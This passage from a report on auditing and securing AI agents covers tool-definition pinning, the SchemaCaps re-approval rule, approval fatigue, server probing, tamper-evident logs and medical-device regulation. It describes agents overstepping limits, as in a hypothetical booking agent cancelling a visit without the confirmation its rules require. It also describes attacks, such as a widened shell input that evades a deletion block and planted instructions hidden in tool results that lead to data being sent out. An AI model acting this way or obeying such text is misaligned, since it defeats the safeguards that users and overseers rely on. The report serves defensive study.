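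Neither method can correct a mistake in the first approval. mcpseal's setup command records whatever definitions the servers offer when it runs. If the clinic ran it after the messaging company had added "Include the reason for the appointment", that sentence would pass every later check. If the company then removed the sentence, mcpseal would block the corrected version. The clinic should therefore review approved text from time to time, even if it hasn't changed.

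### How SchemaCaps decides when to ask

A client that pins the whole definition asks for approval again after every change, even a corrected spelling. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) proposes that the client ask again only when a new input schema would let the agent do something the approved one didn't.

Their main example is Desktop Commander, an MCP server that lets an agent run commands on the user's computer. In version 0.1.34, its `execute_command` tool accepted a command and a time limit, and rejected any other input. Version 0.1.35 added an optional input called `shell`, which lets the agent choose the program that interprets the command. Every old call still worked, so the change was harmless by the usual standard of software maintenance, but it could let the agent bypass a user's safety rule. If the rule blocks `rm`, the command for deleting files in one shell,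 the agent could now choose another shell where the command is `del`, which the rule would not block.

Let $[S]$ be the set of all inputs that the approved schema $S$ accepts, and let $S'$ be the new schema. The new schema is backward compatible if it accepts everything the old one did:

$$[S] \subseteq [S']$$

SchemaCaps checks the opposite direction. For each input $a$, the values that the new schema allows must all be values that the old one allowed:

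$$\pi_a[S'] \subseteq \pi_a[S]$$

Here $\pi_a[S]$ is the set of values that input $a$ can take. Under the old schema, `shell` could only be $\bot$, which means the agent gives no value and the server decides. Under the new one, it can be $\bot$ or any text. The new set is larger, so the client asks for approval again.

Whenever a definition changes, the client applies the rule in this order.

1. If the server's identity has changed, the client suspends all of its tools.
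2. If a tool loses its read-only label, or gains a label marking it as destructive or as reaching outside systems, the client suspends that tool.
3. If the input schema is the same, the client accepts the new definition, even if the description or title has changed.
4. Otherwise, it compares the values each input can take. If none has gained a new value, it accepts the definition silently. If any has, or the comparison is inconclusive, it suspends the tool and asks.

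A tool that newly gains a read-only label passes the second step, although that change could lead some clients to stop asking for approval.

An input that sets the web address where data is sent gives the agent more power than one that limits the number of search results. Users can supply a list of harmless inputs for the client to ignore, but SchemaCaps treats every input as important by default. Ameur and colleagues also tried labeling inputs automatically by name. By human judgment, a quarter of the inputs this method flagged as powerful were not, and it missed at least 40% of those that were.

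Checking inputs one at a time can miss a change in how they combine. Suppose a tool requires either a file's identifier or its full path. The agent can already omit either one if it provides the other, so if a new version requires neither, checking each input separately finds no change. But the agent can now omit both and let the server choose the file. When a schema links inputs in this way, the client treats the result as inconclusive and asks for approval again.

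Ameur and colleagues proved, using software that checks each step, that a series of silently accepted changes can't add up to new powers if each comparison is correct. When they tested the comparisons, they found that an earlier version of the rule had silently accepted 27 of 330 artificial changes that gave an agent more power. Of these, 24 removed an input that had been required or had a default value, which left the choice to the server. The corrected rule accepted none of the 330 changes and none of the 333 in a second set.

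They also staged attacks in which an update made it possible to send a report to an outsider, and a program then followed planted instructions to do so. The standard SchemaCaps rule and pinning both blocked the attacks that used a wider schema, but a rule based on backward compatibility let them through. The researchers used a scripted program, not a language model, so the test measured what the client would block but not how often an agent would follow the instructions.

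### What existing clients do

On September 30, 2026, Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight products to see what happens when an approved tool's input schema widens. They ran four against a test server that, during a session, removed a restriction from a file-reading tool and added an input for an outside web address. For the other four, they relied on source code or documentation.

| Product | What happens when the schema widens | Evidence |
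|---|---|---|
| MCP's TypeScript and Python software kits | The new definition takes effect silently | Test and source code |
| Vercel's AI SDK | The same by default, but an optional check reports any change | Test and source code |
| VS Code | Approvals carry over because they depend on the tool's name | Source code |
| Claude Code | The list refreshes, and permission rules match tool names | Documentation |
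| Claude Desktop and Cursor | Unknown | Documentation |
| mcp-scan (a security scanner) | No warning, because it hashes only the description | Test and source code |

None of the six products whose behavior could be determined asked for approval again after approved text changed. The tested version of mcp-scan was one of the last with pinning, which its developers removed in version 0.4.6. A company that wants this protection therefore has to turn on an optional check, such as the one Vercel offers, or run a separate program, such as mcpseal, between the agent and its servers.

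### How many re-approvals each rule demands

To compare the rules on real changes, Ameur and colleagues collected 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026. They compared each release with the next one in the sample and found 1,197 cases where an existing tool's input schema had changed. In 580 of these, every old call still worked, but 412 of the 580 gave the agent at least one new option. By human judgment, at least 76 added or widened an input that determines what the agent acts on, where data goes or how something runs.

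The table shows how often each rule would have asked for approval again on tools that were already in use.

| Rule | Re-approvals | Compatible changes that widened a schema, accepted silently | Changes to a description or title alone, accepted silently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pin the schema and description | 2,004 | 0 | 0 |
| Pin the schema only | 1,197 | 0 | 807 |
| SchemaCaps without labels | 645 | 0 | 807 |
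| Require backward compatibility | 617 | 412 | 807 |

SchemaCaps asks only 28 more questions than the backward compatibility rule, but many of its questions concern different changes. The compatibility rule triggers a question when old calls would stop working, even if the new version only restricts the agent. SchemaCaps ignores such restrictions and asks about the 412 changes that gave the agent more options.

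SchemaCaps produces 68% fewer approval requests for existing tools than pinning the schema and description does. The servers also added 907 new tools, which need approval under any rule. Including these, pinning produces 2,911 requests and SchemaCaps produces 1,552, or 47% fewer.

Most of the saving disappears for an auditor of text that shapes the model's behavior. SchemaCaps silently accepts all 807 changes to a description or title alone, even though these can steer the model. The messaging company's sentence about the reason for the appointment would pass because it doesn't change the schema. A reworded description of a single input would also pass, because the wording doesn't affect which values the schema accepts. If the clinic used SchemaCaps for schemas and also pinned descriptions, it would face at least 1,450 questions on the same data, a saving of at most about 28%.

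The counts come from the official example servers and 15 of the most downloaded others. All of these run on the user's own computer, so the counts may not hold for remote servers like the messaging company's. Changes that gave agents important new powers were also concentrated, with two servers accounting for 62 of the 84 that the automatic labels flagged. One of those two servers had added the same two inputs to 37 tools.

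### Approval fatigue

People tend to pay less attention as approval requests pile up (approval fatigue). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts concern safe commands, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran a controlled test in which it gave 1,053 paid testers coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

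Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had none of their own files at risk and might have been more careful on their own computers. But Claude Code's real users reject 39% of the plans it shows them for approval, compared with 3% of its permission prompts, which suggests people respond differently when they can judge what they are approving.

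Many approval prompts don't give users enough information to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example showing a script's name but not what the script would do. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts when tired or short of time. An agent that learned from such approvals could treat an action as trusted when the user had just been too tired or rushed to check it.

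Code review shows a similar trend over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second. Their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. However, the study didn't measure the code's quality, and the agents may have improved enough to deserve the extra approvals.

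Reducing the number of prompts doesn't necessarily make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants decided on each action individually. Others first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the share of unrequested actions that participants blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower with rules. Participants who set rules had mostly chosen "ask" and then approved the actions when prompted. They had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in their group.

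The probability that a client stops a harmful change is

$$P(\text{stopped}) = P(\text{asked}) \times P(\text{refused} \mid \text{asked})$$

Suppose the rates from Anthropic's test applied to tool definitions. A reviewer who was asked about every harmful change, and grew tired from the questions, would refuse only 5% of them. If the reviewer were instead asked about only half of the harmful changes, and stayed alert enough to refuse 17% of those, 8.5% of all harmful changes would be stopped. Yan's result, however, suggests that the refusal rate might not rise when reviewers are asked fewer questions.

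None of these studies tested how people review changed tool definitions, and Ameur and colleagues didn't measure how many of SchemaCaps' questions users would find unnecessary. The clinic can at least avoid the worst conditions by sending the questions to a developer instead of interrupting a conversation with a patient, showing the old and new text side by side, and combining all the changes in one release into a single question. A developer who sees "Include the reason for the appointment" marked as new text has a fair chance of noticing the problem.

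### Different behavior behind the same definition

All of these rules compare definitions, so none of them would notice if the messaging company started adding advertisements to every text.

*ProbeID* checks what a tool does. When someone approves a tool, the program sends it test inputs and saves the answers. Later it sends a secret random selection of the same inputs and compares the new answers with the saved ones, ignoring details that should vary, such as timestamps. If the answers differ too much, it rejects the tool.

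For eleven weeks, the researchers kept checking the 59 real tools described earlier. The same seven were still giving different answers at the end: the three weather tools, the three that had changed after a reinstallation, and one that recommends pages of Amazon's cloud documentation. The documentation tool's answers drifted gradually, from 0.10 after a day to 1.00 by day 55, on a scale where 0 means identical answers and 1 means completely different ones. Two other tools on the same server didn't change at all.

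The reinstalled tools differed only in their error messages, which came from a package whose version the servers hadn't locked. The clinic could prevent this kind of change on a server it runs itself by locking the version of every package the server depends on. Locking packages wouldn't have stopped the drift in the documentation tool, because that tool gets its answers from an outside service. The researchers found no evidence of malice in any of the seven cases.

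How many probes a check needs depends on how much of the tool's behavior has changed. If a change affects a fraction $\phi$ of inputs, the chance that at least one of $m$ random probes reveals it is

$$1 - (1 - \phi)^m$$

Eight probes have a 94% chance of finding a change that affects 30% of inputs, but only a 34% chance of finding one that affects 5%. Finding the smaller change with 95% probability takes 59 probes. These figures assume that the tool normally gives the same answer to the same input, but 16 of the 59 tools didn't.

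The researchers also tested whether the checks protect a working agent. They gave an agent 16 tasks and secretly replaced four servers with altered copies that had the same definitions but returned some wrong answers. The table compares runs without checks to runs with two kinds of check.

| Check before using a tool | Probe calls | Wrong answers that reached the agent | Tasks affected |
|---|---|---|---|
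| None | 0 | 93 | 15 of 16 |
| Up to 512 probes, with partial credit for similar answers | 126,428 | 20 | 9 of 16 |
| Up to 32 probes, with exact matches required | 8,412 | 22 | 8 of 16 |

Neither check raised a false alarm when the servers were genuine. The cheaper one did about as well as the other because these tools always gave the same answer to the same input. With tools whose answers vary, such as weather forecasts, an exact comparison has to allow for so much normal variation that it can miss real changes. Applied to the 59 real tools, the cheaper check refused only three of the seven that had changed. For three of the four it missed, the researchers had saved only one probe each.

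The wrong answers that still got through came from two tools whose probes never triggered the altered behavior. One tool calculated a property of a table of numbers that the agent had stored earlier. Its probes referred to tables that didn't exist, so the genuine and altered servers returned the same error. The benchmark scored every task as successful with or without the wrong answers, so the agent's success rate alone would not have revealed the problem.

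The harness would have to probe the clinic's messaging tool by sending real texts, perhaps to a phone the clinic owns, unless the company offered a test mode. It could then detect an added advertisement or a message that never arrived. But probes could not reveal that the company had begun keeping a copy of every text, because the tool's responses would stay the same.

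## Records that let an auditor reconstruct a decision

The clinic can pin its messaging tool's definition, but its agent will still read policies, notes and messages that nobody has reviewed. When this text leads to a bad decision, the clinic has to reconstruct what happened from its records. Good records can show exactly what the agent read before it acted, but they give only partial evidence of why it acted.

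### What to keep for one action

For each action, the clinic's harness should save:

- the exact context it sent to the model, in the original order
- the model name and version that the provider reported, and settings such as temperature, which controls how much the model's choices vary
- any search query, with the identity, hash and score of each document the search returned
- the memory entries in the context, each with a link to the conversation it came from
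- the tool definitions in force, with the address of the server that supplied each one
- the tool call with its inputs, any approval, the result and the time

The saved context contains the wording of the documents, notes and definitions, and the other entries show where each piece came from. The record still leaves out any text that the provider adds on its own servers.

Many companies log their software's activity in a common format called OpenTelemetry, but its standard fields leave out much of what an auditor needs to reconstruct a decision by default. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, logging code should omit instructions, inputs and outputs unless the developer opts in, because they are sensitive and often large. Tool definitions, tool inputs and tool results are also optional. A log of retrieved documents should include at least an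 identifier and a score for each, but an identifier such as "late-changes" doesn't show which version of the document the agent read. OpenTelemetry has since moved these conventions to a separate repository, so the current rules may differ.

Products also differ in what they log. Vercel's AI SDK records inputs and outputs by default once a developer connects a logging service, while NVIDIA's software for restricting what agents do records message text only if the operator turns this on. The clinic therefore needs to check what a few real log entries contain.

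### Full copies, hashes and index snapshots

The simplest method is to save a full copy of the context for every model call, but each copy repeats most of the previous one. If the first call has $B$ tokens and each later call adds $d$ more, full copies of $n$ calls take up

$$nB + d\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

tokens, while saving each piece of text once takes only $B + d(n-1)$. For a conversation of ten calls that starts at 5,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 per call, that is 95,000 tokens compared with 14,000.

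A content store saves each piece of text once. The harness hashes the text and stores it under that hash, unless it is already there. The record of each call is a short list of hashes, and an auditor can rebuild the exact context by looking them up in order. All patients share the same system prompt, so the store needs only one copy of it per release.

If the store loses a policy's text, an auditor can't recover it from the hash. The auditor can only use the hash to check a surviving copy, for example by typing in an old printout exactly and hashing it to confirm that the agent read that version. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) gives the same warning about its own logging system. The clinic therefore has to back up the content store and keep it for as long as the records that refer to it. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for systems with a lot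 of data or sensitive data, but it hadn't yet defined a common way to write the references, so the clinic would have to document its own.

Saved contexts also can't show what a search missed. If the surgery department's rule ranked sixth and the agent read only five documents, the rule appears nowhere in the context. To discover this, an auditor has to repeat the query on the index as it was that day. The clinic can allow this by saving a nightly list of the hashes of its 1,000 documents, along with the name of the embedding model and the way the program split the texts. At 32 bytes per hash, each list takes 32 kilobytes, and the content store needs to add only the documents that changed. If the clinic rents its embedding model, it should save the vectors too, because the provider may withdraw the model.

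### The cancelled visit

Suppose a patient writes on a Tuesday morning that they may not be able to make Thursday's visit. They want to know whether there is a later slot, but the agent cancels the visit. The patient complains the following week. An ordinary log of tool calls shows this:

| Time | Tool | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Look up patient | Patient 4417 | Found |
| 10:02:14 | Search policies | "patient cannot attend" | 5 documents |
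| 10:02:19 | Cancel visit | Visit 88213 | Cancelled |
| 10:02:22 | Send text | Patient's number and message | Sent |

The auditor can establish from this log what the agent did and when. If the clinic's system logs confirmations, the auditor can also see that the patient never gave one, so the agent broke the clinic's rule. But the log doesn't show why the agent acted as it did.

With full records, the auditor can open the context that the model received just before the cancellation. It contains four relevant texts:

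- The system prompt from release 14 includes the rule to get a patient's confirmation before cancelling.
- A policy document has the sentence "If a patient can't attend, cancel at once so we can offer the slot to someone else." Staff added it on Monday for receptionists, who would confirm by phone. They reworded it on Wednesday, so it is no longer in the folder.
- A memory note reads "Patients dislike being asked to confirm."
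- The patient's message mentions a possible problem with Thursday but doesn't request a cancellation.

Only the full records show that the agent had read a note favoring cancellation without confirmation. With those records, staff can delete the note and check other documents for directions meant only for receptionists. If they had only the tool log, they might rewrite the system prompt instead, even though it already had the right rule.

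The nightly index contained the faulty sentence on Tuesday and Wednesday, so other patients may have been affected. Staff can also search the records for that document's hash, list every conversation in which the agent read it, and check those conversations for other cancellations made without confirmation.

### The cost of recording, and recovery without logs

Nian and colleagues, whose definition of auditability this report uses, support it with three sets of experiments, all using tools they developed. The first was a scan of six prominent open-source agent projects, which produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. They argue that projects with such basic weaknesses are unlikely to produce trustworthy records. The scan doesn't test this directly, since a project can accept unchecked input and still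 log every call.

The second set tested Aegis, a program that sits between the model and its tools. It checks each call against rules before the tool runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a signed record of the decision. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

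These results suggest that delay isn't a good reason to skip checks and records. However, Aegis records the tool's name, inputs, output, time and rule decision, but not the text that led to the call. With a rule requiring confirmation, it could have stopped the clinic's cancellation, but its records wouldn't have revealed the faulty policy document.

In the third set, the researchers tried to recover information after the logs were gone. Their method hides a statistical pattern in the words that agents write, so someone with the key can later work out which agent wrote which part of a text. In teams of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly. In a separate test that removed all agent identifiers, it identified the right agent in only 21.5% to 24.5% of cases, though the other methods did so in at most 4.2%. The method has to be running when the agents write the text,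 and it can't recover what they had read. It would be of little use to the clinic, which has only one agent.

### Recording text each time it moves

The harness can also change text when passing it from one tool call to the next, for example by shortening a long conversation or merging several memories into one. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, November 2026) proposes that the harness write a record at each of eight such transfers.

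| Transfer | Some of what the harness records |
|---|---|
| Reading a message or tool result | Its source, a label for how far to trust it, and its hash |
| Assembling the context | Hashes of instruction files, tool definitions and recalled memories |
| Shortening the conversation | Which of the user's conditions survived, and where to find the full text |
| Writing a memory | The passages behind it, who wrote it, and how much authority it has |
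| Merging memories | The entries that went in, and any that the result replaced |
| Taking an action | The tool, its inputs, the approval, and how often the agent has used that approval |
| Returning to an earlier state | What the harness restored, and which outside effects remain |
| Handing work to another agent | The task, the permissions passed on, and the result |

Each record lists the hashes of the input and output texts, so an auditor can trace a text back to its sources. The clinic's auditor could start at the cancellation, find the note about confirmations, and trace it to the three conversations behind it. The auditor might find that the patients had complained only about being asked twice, and that the agent dropped this detail when it merged its notes.

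Shah and Kathrotia tested the scheme on 240 runs. Half of the runs contained a planted fault, such as an instruction hidden in a tool result or a condition lost in a summary.

| Type of record | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty runs traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| OpenTelemetry traces | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Transfer records | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

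Removing the links between texts reduced the share traced to the right step from 98.3% to 48.3%. The records averaged 524 bytes, and seven of the eight kinds had a median write time of 22 microseconds or less. These times exclude checks that need a model, such as whether a summary preserved a condition in different words.

The researchers planted the kinds of fault that their records were designed to expose, so the method would probably do worse on real failures. *DeFA* (2026) reports a lower figure for logs that lack these links. Its method infers which steps depended on which others, and it found the exact faulty step in 52.7% of cases on Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents. Without the inferred dependencies, the figure dropped to 42.4%. The two studies used different runs, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but in both, knowing how one step fed into another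 helped to locate the fault.

### Following a call into another company's logs

The clinic's records show that its agent asked the messaging company to send a text, but not what happened on the company's server. If the patient says the text never arrived, the clinic and the company have to match their logs. Matching by time is unreliable when the company handles thousands of messages a minute.

A trace identifier links the records that different companies keep of the same conversation. When a conversation begins, the clinic's harness generates a long random number and attaches it to each tool call in that conversation. The messaging company's server logs the number and passes it to any other system it calls. Staff at both companies can then search for the number and put the matching entries in order.

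The Model Context Protocol fixes the names of the three fields that carry this information. The main one, `traceparent`, holds the trace's ID and identifies the step that made the call. The other two, `tracestate` and `baggage`, carry extra details. The project fixed the names because a program that looks for `traceparent` couldn't follow the trace if another program gave the field a longer name.

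The number only links the entries, so each company still has to keep its own records. A server may also ignore the number or log nothing under it. The clinic should therefore require the messaging company, by contract, to record the number. The clinic should also keep patients' names out of `baggage`, since the messaging company receives its contents.

### Detecting changes to the log

In a dispute, the patient may suspect that the clinic altered its records. A hash chain makes alterations detectable by including the hash of each record in the next one:

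$$h_i = H(r_i \,\|\, h_{i-1})$$

Here $r_i$ is record $i$, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two pieces of data. If someone changes record 40, its hash no longer matches the one used in record 41. But someone who can rewrite the entire log can also recompute every hash after the change. *aiAuthZ* (2026) therefore recommends keeping the latest hash outside the system, where the administrators can't alter it.

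Bindschaedler and colleagues add a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of a batch of records in pairs until a single hash remains. With a batch of 100, the clinic can prove that one record belongs to the batch by disclosing that record and seven hashes, without revealing other patients' records.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 artificial events at ten positions. The hash chain alone revealed edits and deletions at nine of them but missed those to the last record, which has no successor. Adding the tree exposed tampering there too. Neither could detect a second, internally consistent log with a different history. To catch that, the researchers had to compare it with hashes they had published on a blockchain, at an estimated cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events. They consider storage that nobody can overwrite sufficient for internal audits, and a blockchain worthwhile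 only if the parties haven't agreed on a neutral record keeper.

An intact log may still be incomplete, because an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry. The log also does not prove what happened outside the agent. *Right to History* (2026) notes that such a log shows what an agent claims to have done. The clinic's auditor should therefore check in the booking system that the agent cancelled visit 88213.

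### Replaying the run

People use "replay" for two procedures. In one, a program feeds the saved model outputs and tool results back through the harness without calling the model. This reproduces the recorded conversation and lets developers test changes to the surrounding code. In the other, the clinic sends the saved context to the model again, and the model makes a new decision. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) calls this a new experiment because the provider may have changed the model since. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that a rerun in which the agent searches today's policy folder answers a different question from one that uses the saved search results.

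*Chronicle* (2026) describes a mixture of the two, in which a developer runs one part of a recorded incident with new code and replays the rest from the record. In a test with six recorded failures, replaying everything from the record gave identical results 20 times in a row. The clinic could use the mixed method to test a new cancellation tool that requires confirmation. It would replay Tuesday's conversation up to the cancellation and check that the new tool does not cancel without confirmation, all without affecting a real appointment.

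Even a replay that doesn't call the model can differ from the original run if the record omits part of the system's state. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, reran the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web apps. Only 42 reruns matched the originals in printed text, database changes and test results. When they also reset the random number generator before every step, 68 matched.

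Most of the mismatches were minor. In 25 of the 29 runs that did not match, the first difference was in the expiry time of a login token, and in 24 of those the databases and test results still matched at the end. But Liu and Lu then took one run that had passed every check and sent the same password reset request to two reconstructions of it. Both gave the same response, but their databases stored different reset codes because their random number generators were in different states. None of the checks had covered the state of the generators.

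### Testing which text made a difference

The clinic's auditor has two suspects, the policy document and the memory note. To test one, the auditor can remove it from the saved context and call the model many times with the cancellation tool disconnected. The effect of a text $d$ in context $C$ is

$$\Delta_d = P(\text{cancel} \mid C) - P(\text{cancel} \mid C \setminus d)$$

where $C \setminus d$ is the context without that text. Suppose the auditor gets these results:

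| Context | Cancellations in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Complete | 82 |
| Without the policy document | 79 |
| Without the memory note | 80 |
| Without either | 6 |

Removing one text at a time suggests that neither matters, since differences of two or three could easily be due to chance. Removing both shows that together they matter a great deal, because either text alone is enough to make the agent cancel. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same failure with duplicated agents. If two agents supply the same information, removing either one changes nothing, so this test credits neither.

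The Shapley value, a method from game theory, handles such cases by averaging a text's effect over every order in which the texts could be removed. Removing the policy document lowers the count by 3 if the note is still there and by 74 if it isn't, for an average of 38.5. The note's average is 37.5. The two averages add up to 76, the full difference between 82 and 6. Ten suspect texts would produce 1,024 combinations to test, so in practice programs test only a sample.

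Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, applies this approach to the steps of a run. The program repeatedly returns to a recorded step, has the model choose again, and lets the run continue. An early step can seem important merely because rerunning it also reruns every later decision. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which choosing again still changes the outcome. In an artificial example where two steps caused a failure only in combination, the Shapley method gave them nearly equal shares, 0.44 and 0.45. Shah tested the method only on artificial examples with known causes, and it doesn't cover real tools with lasting effects.

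Another test avoids repeated runs by keeping the agent's original output and calculating how much less likely the model would be to produce exactly that output without a given document. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) does this for search systems. The calculation requires the probabilities the model assigns to each token, but *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that hosted models typically don't provide all of them. If the clinic uses a hosted model, it will probably have to rerun the call.

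When removing an item, the auditor also has to consider what else the agent loses. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026) points out that a tool may be the agent's only view of some information. If the auditor took away the policy search tool, the agent would lose access to every policy, so a change in its behavior wouldn't show that one particular document was at fault.

Even a careful test can only give evidence that a text influences the model; it cannot prove what happened on Tuesday. In the example, the model cancelled in 6 out of 100 runs without either text, so the patient's cancellation could have happened without them too. The test also requires the same model. If the provider has retired it, the auditor can only test its successor.

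### Storage, privacy and deletion

Text takes up little storage. If the clinic's agent has 5,000 conversations a month and each adds 9,000 new tokens at about four bytes per token, the content store grows by 180 megabytes a month. Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen need much more space. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that 1,000 transfers produce about half a megabyte of records, but hundreds of megabytes or more if the harness saves full screenshots.

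Privacy is harder to manage, because full records contain everything patients wrote about their health. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026) warns that a tamper-evident log puts the most heavily regulated data in the part of the system that is hardest to change. Laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may also require the clinic to erase a patient's data on request, but removing a record from a hash chain breaks the chain.

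One solution is to keep patients' text out of the chain. *Mandato* (2026) stores only hashes of sensitive inputs in its log. Simple hashes aren't safe for short texts, because anyone could hash all ten billion ten-digit phone numbers and look for a match. The clinic should use hashes that also depend on a secret key.

The clinic can then encrypt each patient's text with a separate key and store the encrypted text outside the chain. To erase the text, the clinic destroys every copy of its key. The chain remains valid because it contains only hashes. Bindschaedler and colleagues caution that the text isn't erased if a master key can regenerate the destroyed key, and that whether this method satisfies the GDPR depends on the circumstances. Separate keys also let the clinic give an outside auditor the keys to three conversations without exposing thousands of others.

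Erasure limits what an auditor can learn. If the clinic erased the patient's message, it could still show that the agent cancelled visit 88213, but not whether the patient had asked for it. A short retention period has the same effect. An agent can store a request in its memory in March and make a mistake because of it in June, so Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping the conversation that produced a memory for as long as the memory exists. Some laws require companies to keep logs, which may limit a person's right to have them erased.

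### Records come after the harm

The main objection to relying on records is that they don't protect the first patient. By the time the clinic hears the complaint, the patient has already missed Thursday's follow-up. Prior review might have caught the receptionists' sentence on Monday. Records also don't help if nobody looks at them, and many patients whose visits disappear will book again without complaining.

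Nian and colleagues respond that a system that blocks bad actions still needs records, because someone has to explain why it blocked one action and allowed another. That is true, but records don't replace prevention. How well records make up for missing review depends on whether the clinic can reverse the action and how soon it notices. If staff check cancellations every evening, they can restore Thursday's visit on Tuesday night, but they can't take back a text message that reveals a medical procedure to a patient's family.

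The clinic can also use document hashes before the agent acts, since its harness already computes one for every document in the context. If the agent requests a cancellation after reading a document whose hash isn't on the approved list, the harness can hold the request until a staff member reviews it. On Tuesday, that would have delayed the cancellation and shown someone the new sentence. Staff could still edit policies without waiting for approval, and the agent could use the new text immediately to answer questions.

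## How regulators treat systems that change after approval

The clinic can decide for itself which changes to its booking agent need a person's approval. US law excludes appointment scheduling software from the definition of a medical device, and the EU AI Act doesn't list booking visits as a high-risk use. Stricter rules apply to agents whose mistakes could injure someone. Suppose a company sells the clinic a second agent that reads messages from patients recovering from surgery and tells them whether to seek emergency care. This symptom agent searches a folder of medical guidance, keeps notes on each patient, and sends texts through the messaging company's tool. The folder, the notes and the tool's description can change while the model and code stay the same.

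### Locked and adaptive algorithms

In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a discussion paper on medical software that learns from data. The agency called an algorithm locked if it always gives the same result for the same input and doesn't change with use. An adaptive algorithm keeps learning after its release. Until then, the FDA had mostly authorized locked algorithms. A maker that wanted to change one significantly had to send the agency a new marketing submission (an application to sell the device).

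The symptom agent doesn't fit well into either the locked or the adaptive category. Its model samples its answers, so it isn't locked even if nobody changes anything. Its weights never change, so it isn't adaptive in the usual sense, but its notes can alter what it tells a patient.

FDA later began to treat the difference between locked and continuously updated devices as a matter of degree. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes expected update frequencies ranging from once a year or less, for a mostly locked device, to continuous. Makers should also explain whether software makes the changes automatically or people take part, and whether every copy of the device gets the same change or each adapts to its own hospital or patients.

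### What the FDA reviews in advance

Makers can now get permission for a change before they make it through a predetermined change control plan. The first plans appeared as early as 2020, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress wrote them into law in December 2022. FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced the 2024 version and kept the same three parts. The last column of this table shows a hypothetical plan for the symptom agent's folder.

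| Part of the plan | What the maker describes | Imagined example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each specific change it intends to make | Every month, replace guidance on the 12 operations the agent already covers with the newest edition |
| Modification protocol | How it will collect data, retrain, test and release, with pass marks set beforehand | Two surgeons read every changed page, and the agent must then recognize at least 98% of the emergencies in a set of test messages |
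| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together | A new page could push an older warning out of the search results, so the test messages cover every existing warning |

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can then release a change without a new submission if the plan lists it and the maker has followed the protocol. The maker records the change in its own quality system. If the new version fails a test and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker must record the failure and not release the change.

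Under the ordinary rule, a change outside the plan needs a new submission if it could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or if it alters the intended use. For lesser changes, the maker mainly has to keep an internal record. If a maker doesn't follow its plan, the FDA can generally treat the device as adulterated and misbranded, and may seize it or seek a court order.

FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a January 2025 webinar, gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. The system's plan allows the maker to speed up detection if accuracy stays above a set level. The maker retrains the software, which becomes 20% faster and just as accurate, so the maker doesn't need a new submission. The maker then wants to use the software with a different dose of the imaging drug. This requires a new submission because the plan doesn't include the change,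 which could affect safety.

The FDA recommends that these plans cover a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, all within the device's intended use. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission. The agency also recommends that makers explain completed changes in the device's labeling, for example with a version history. An auditor could use this history to find out which changes were in force when a patient received bad advice.

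The plan is optional, and the guidance is not legally binding. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that a maker with a plan does not need a separate application for each change the plan covers. A maker without one has to apply each time it wants to make a significant change.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Commission considers agents to be AI systems under the Act. But *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. The symptom agent would probably be high-risk because it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale. An agent that assesses people's creditworthiness would usually be high-risk too.

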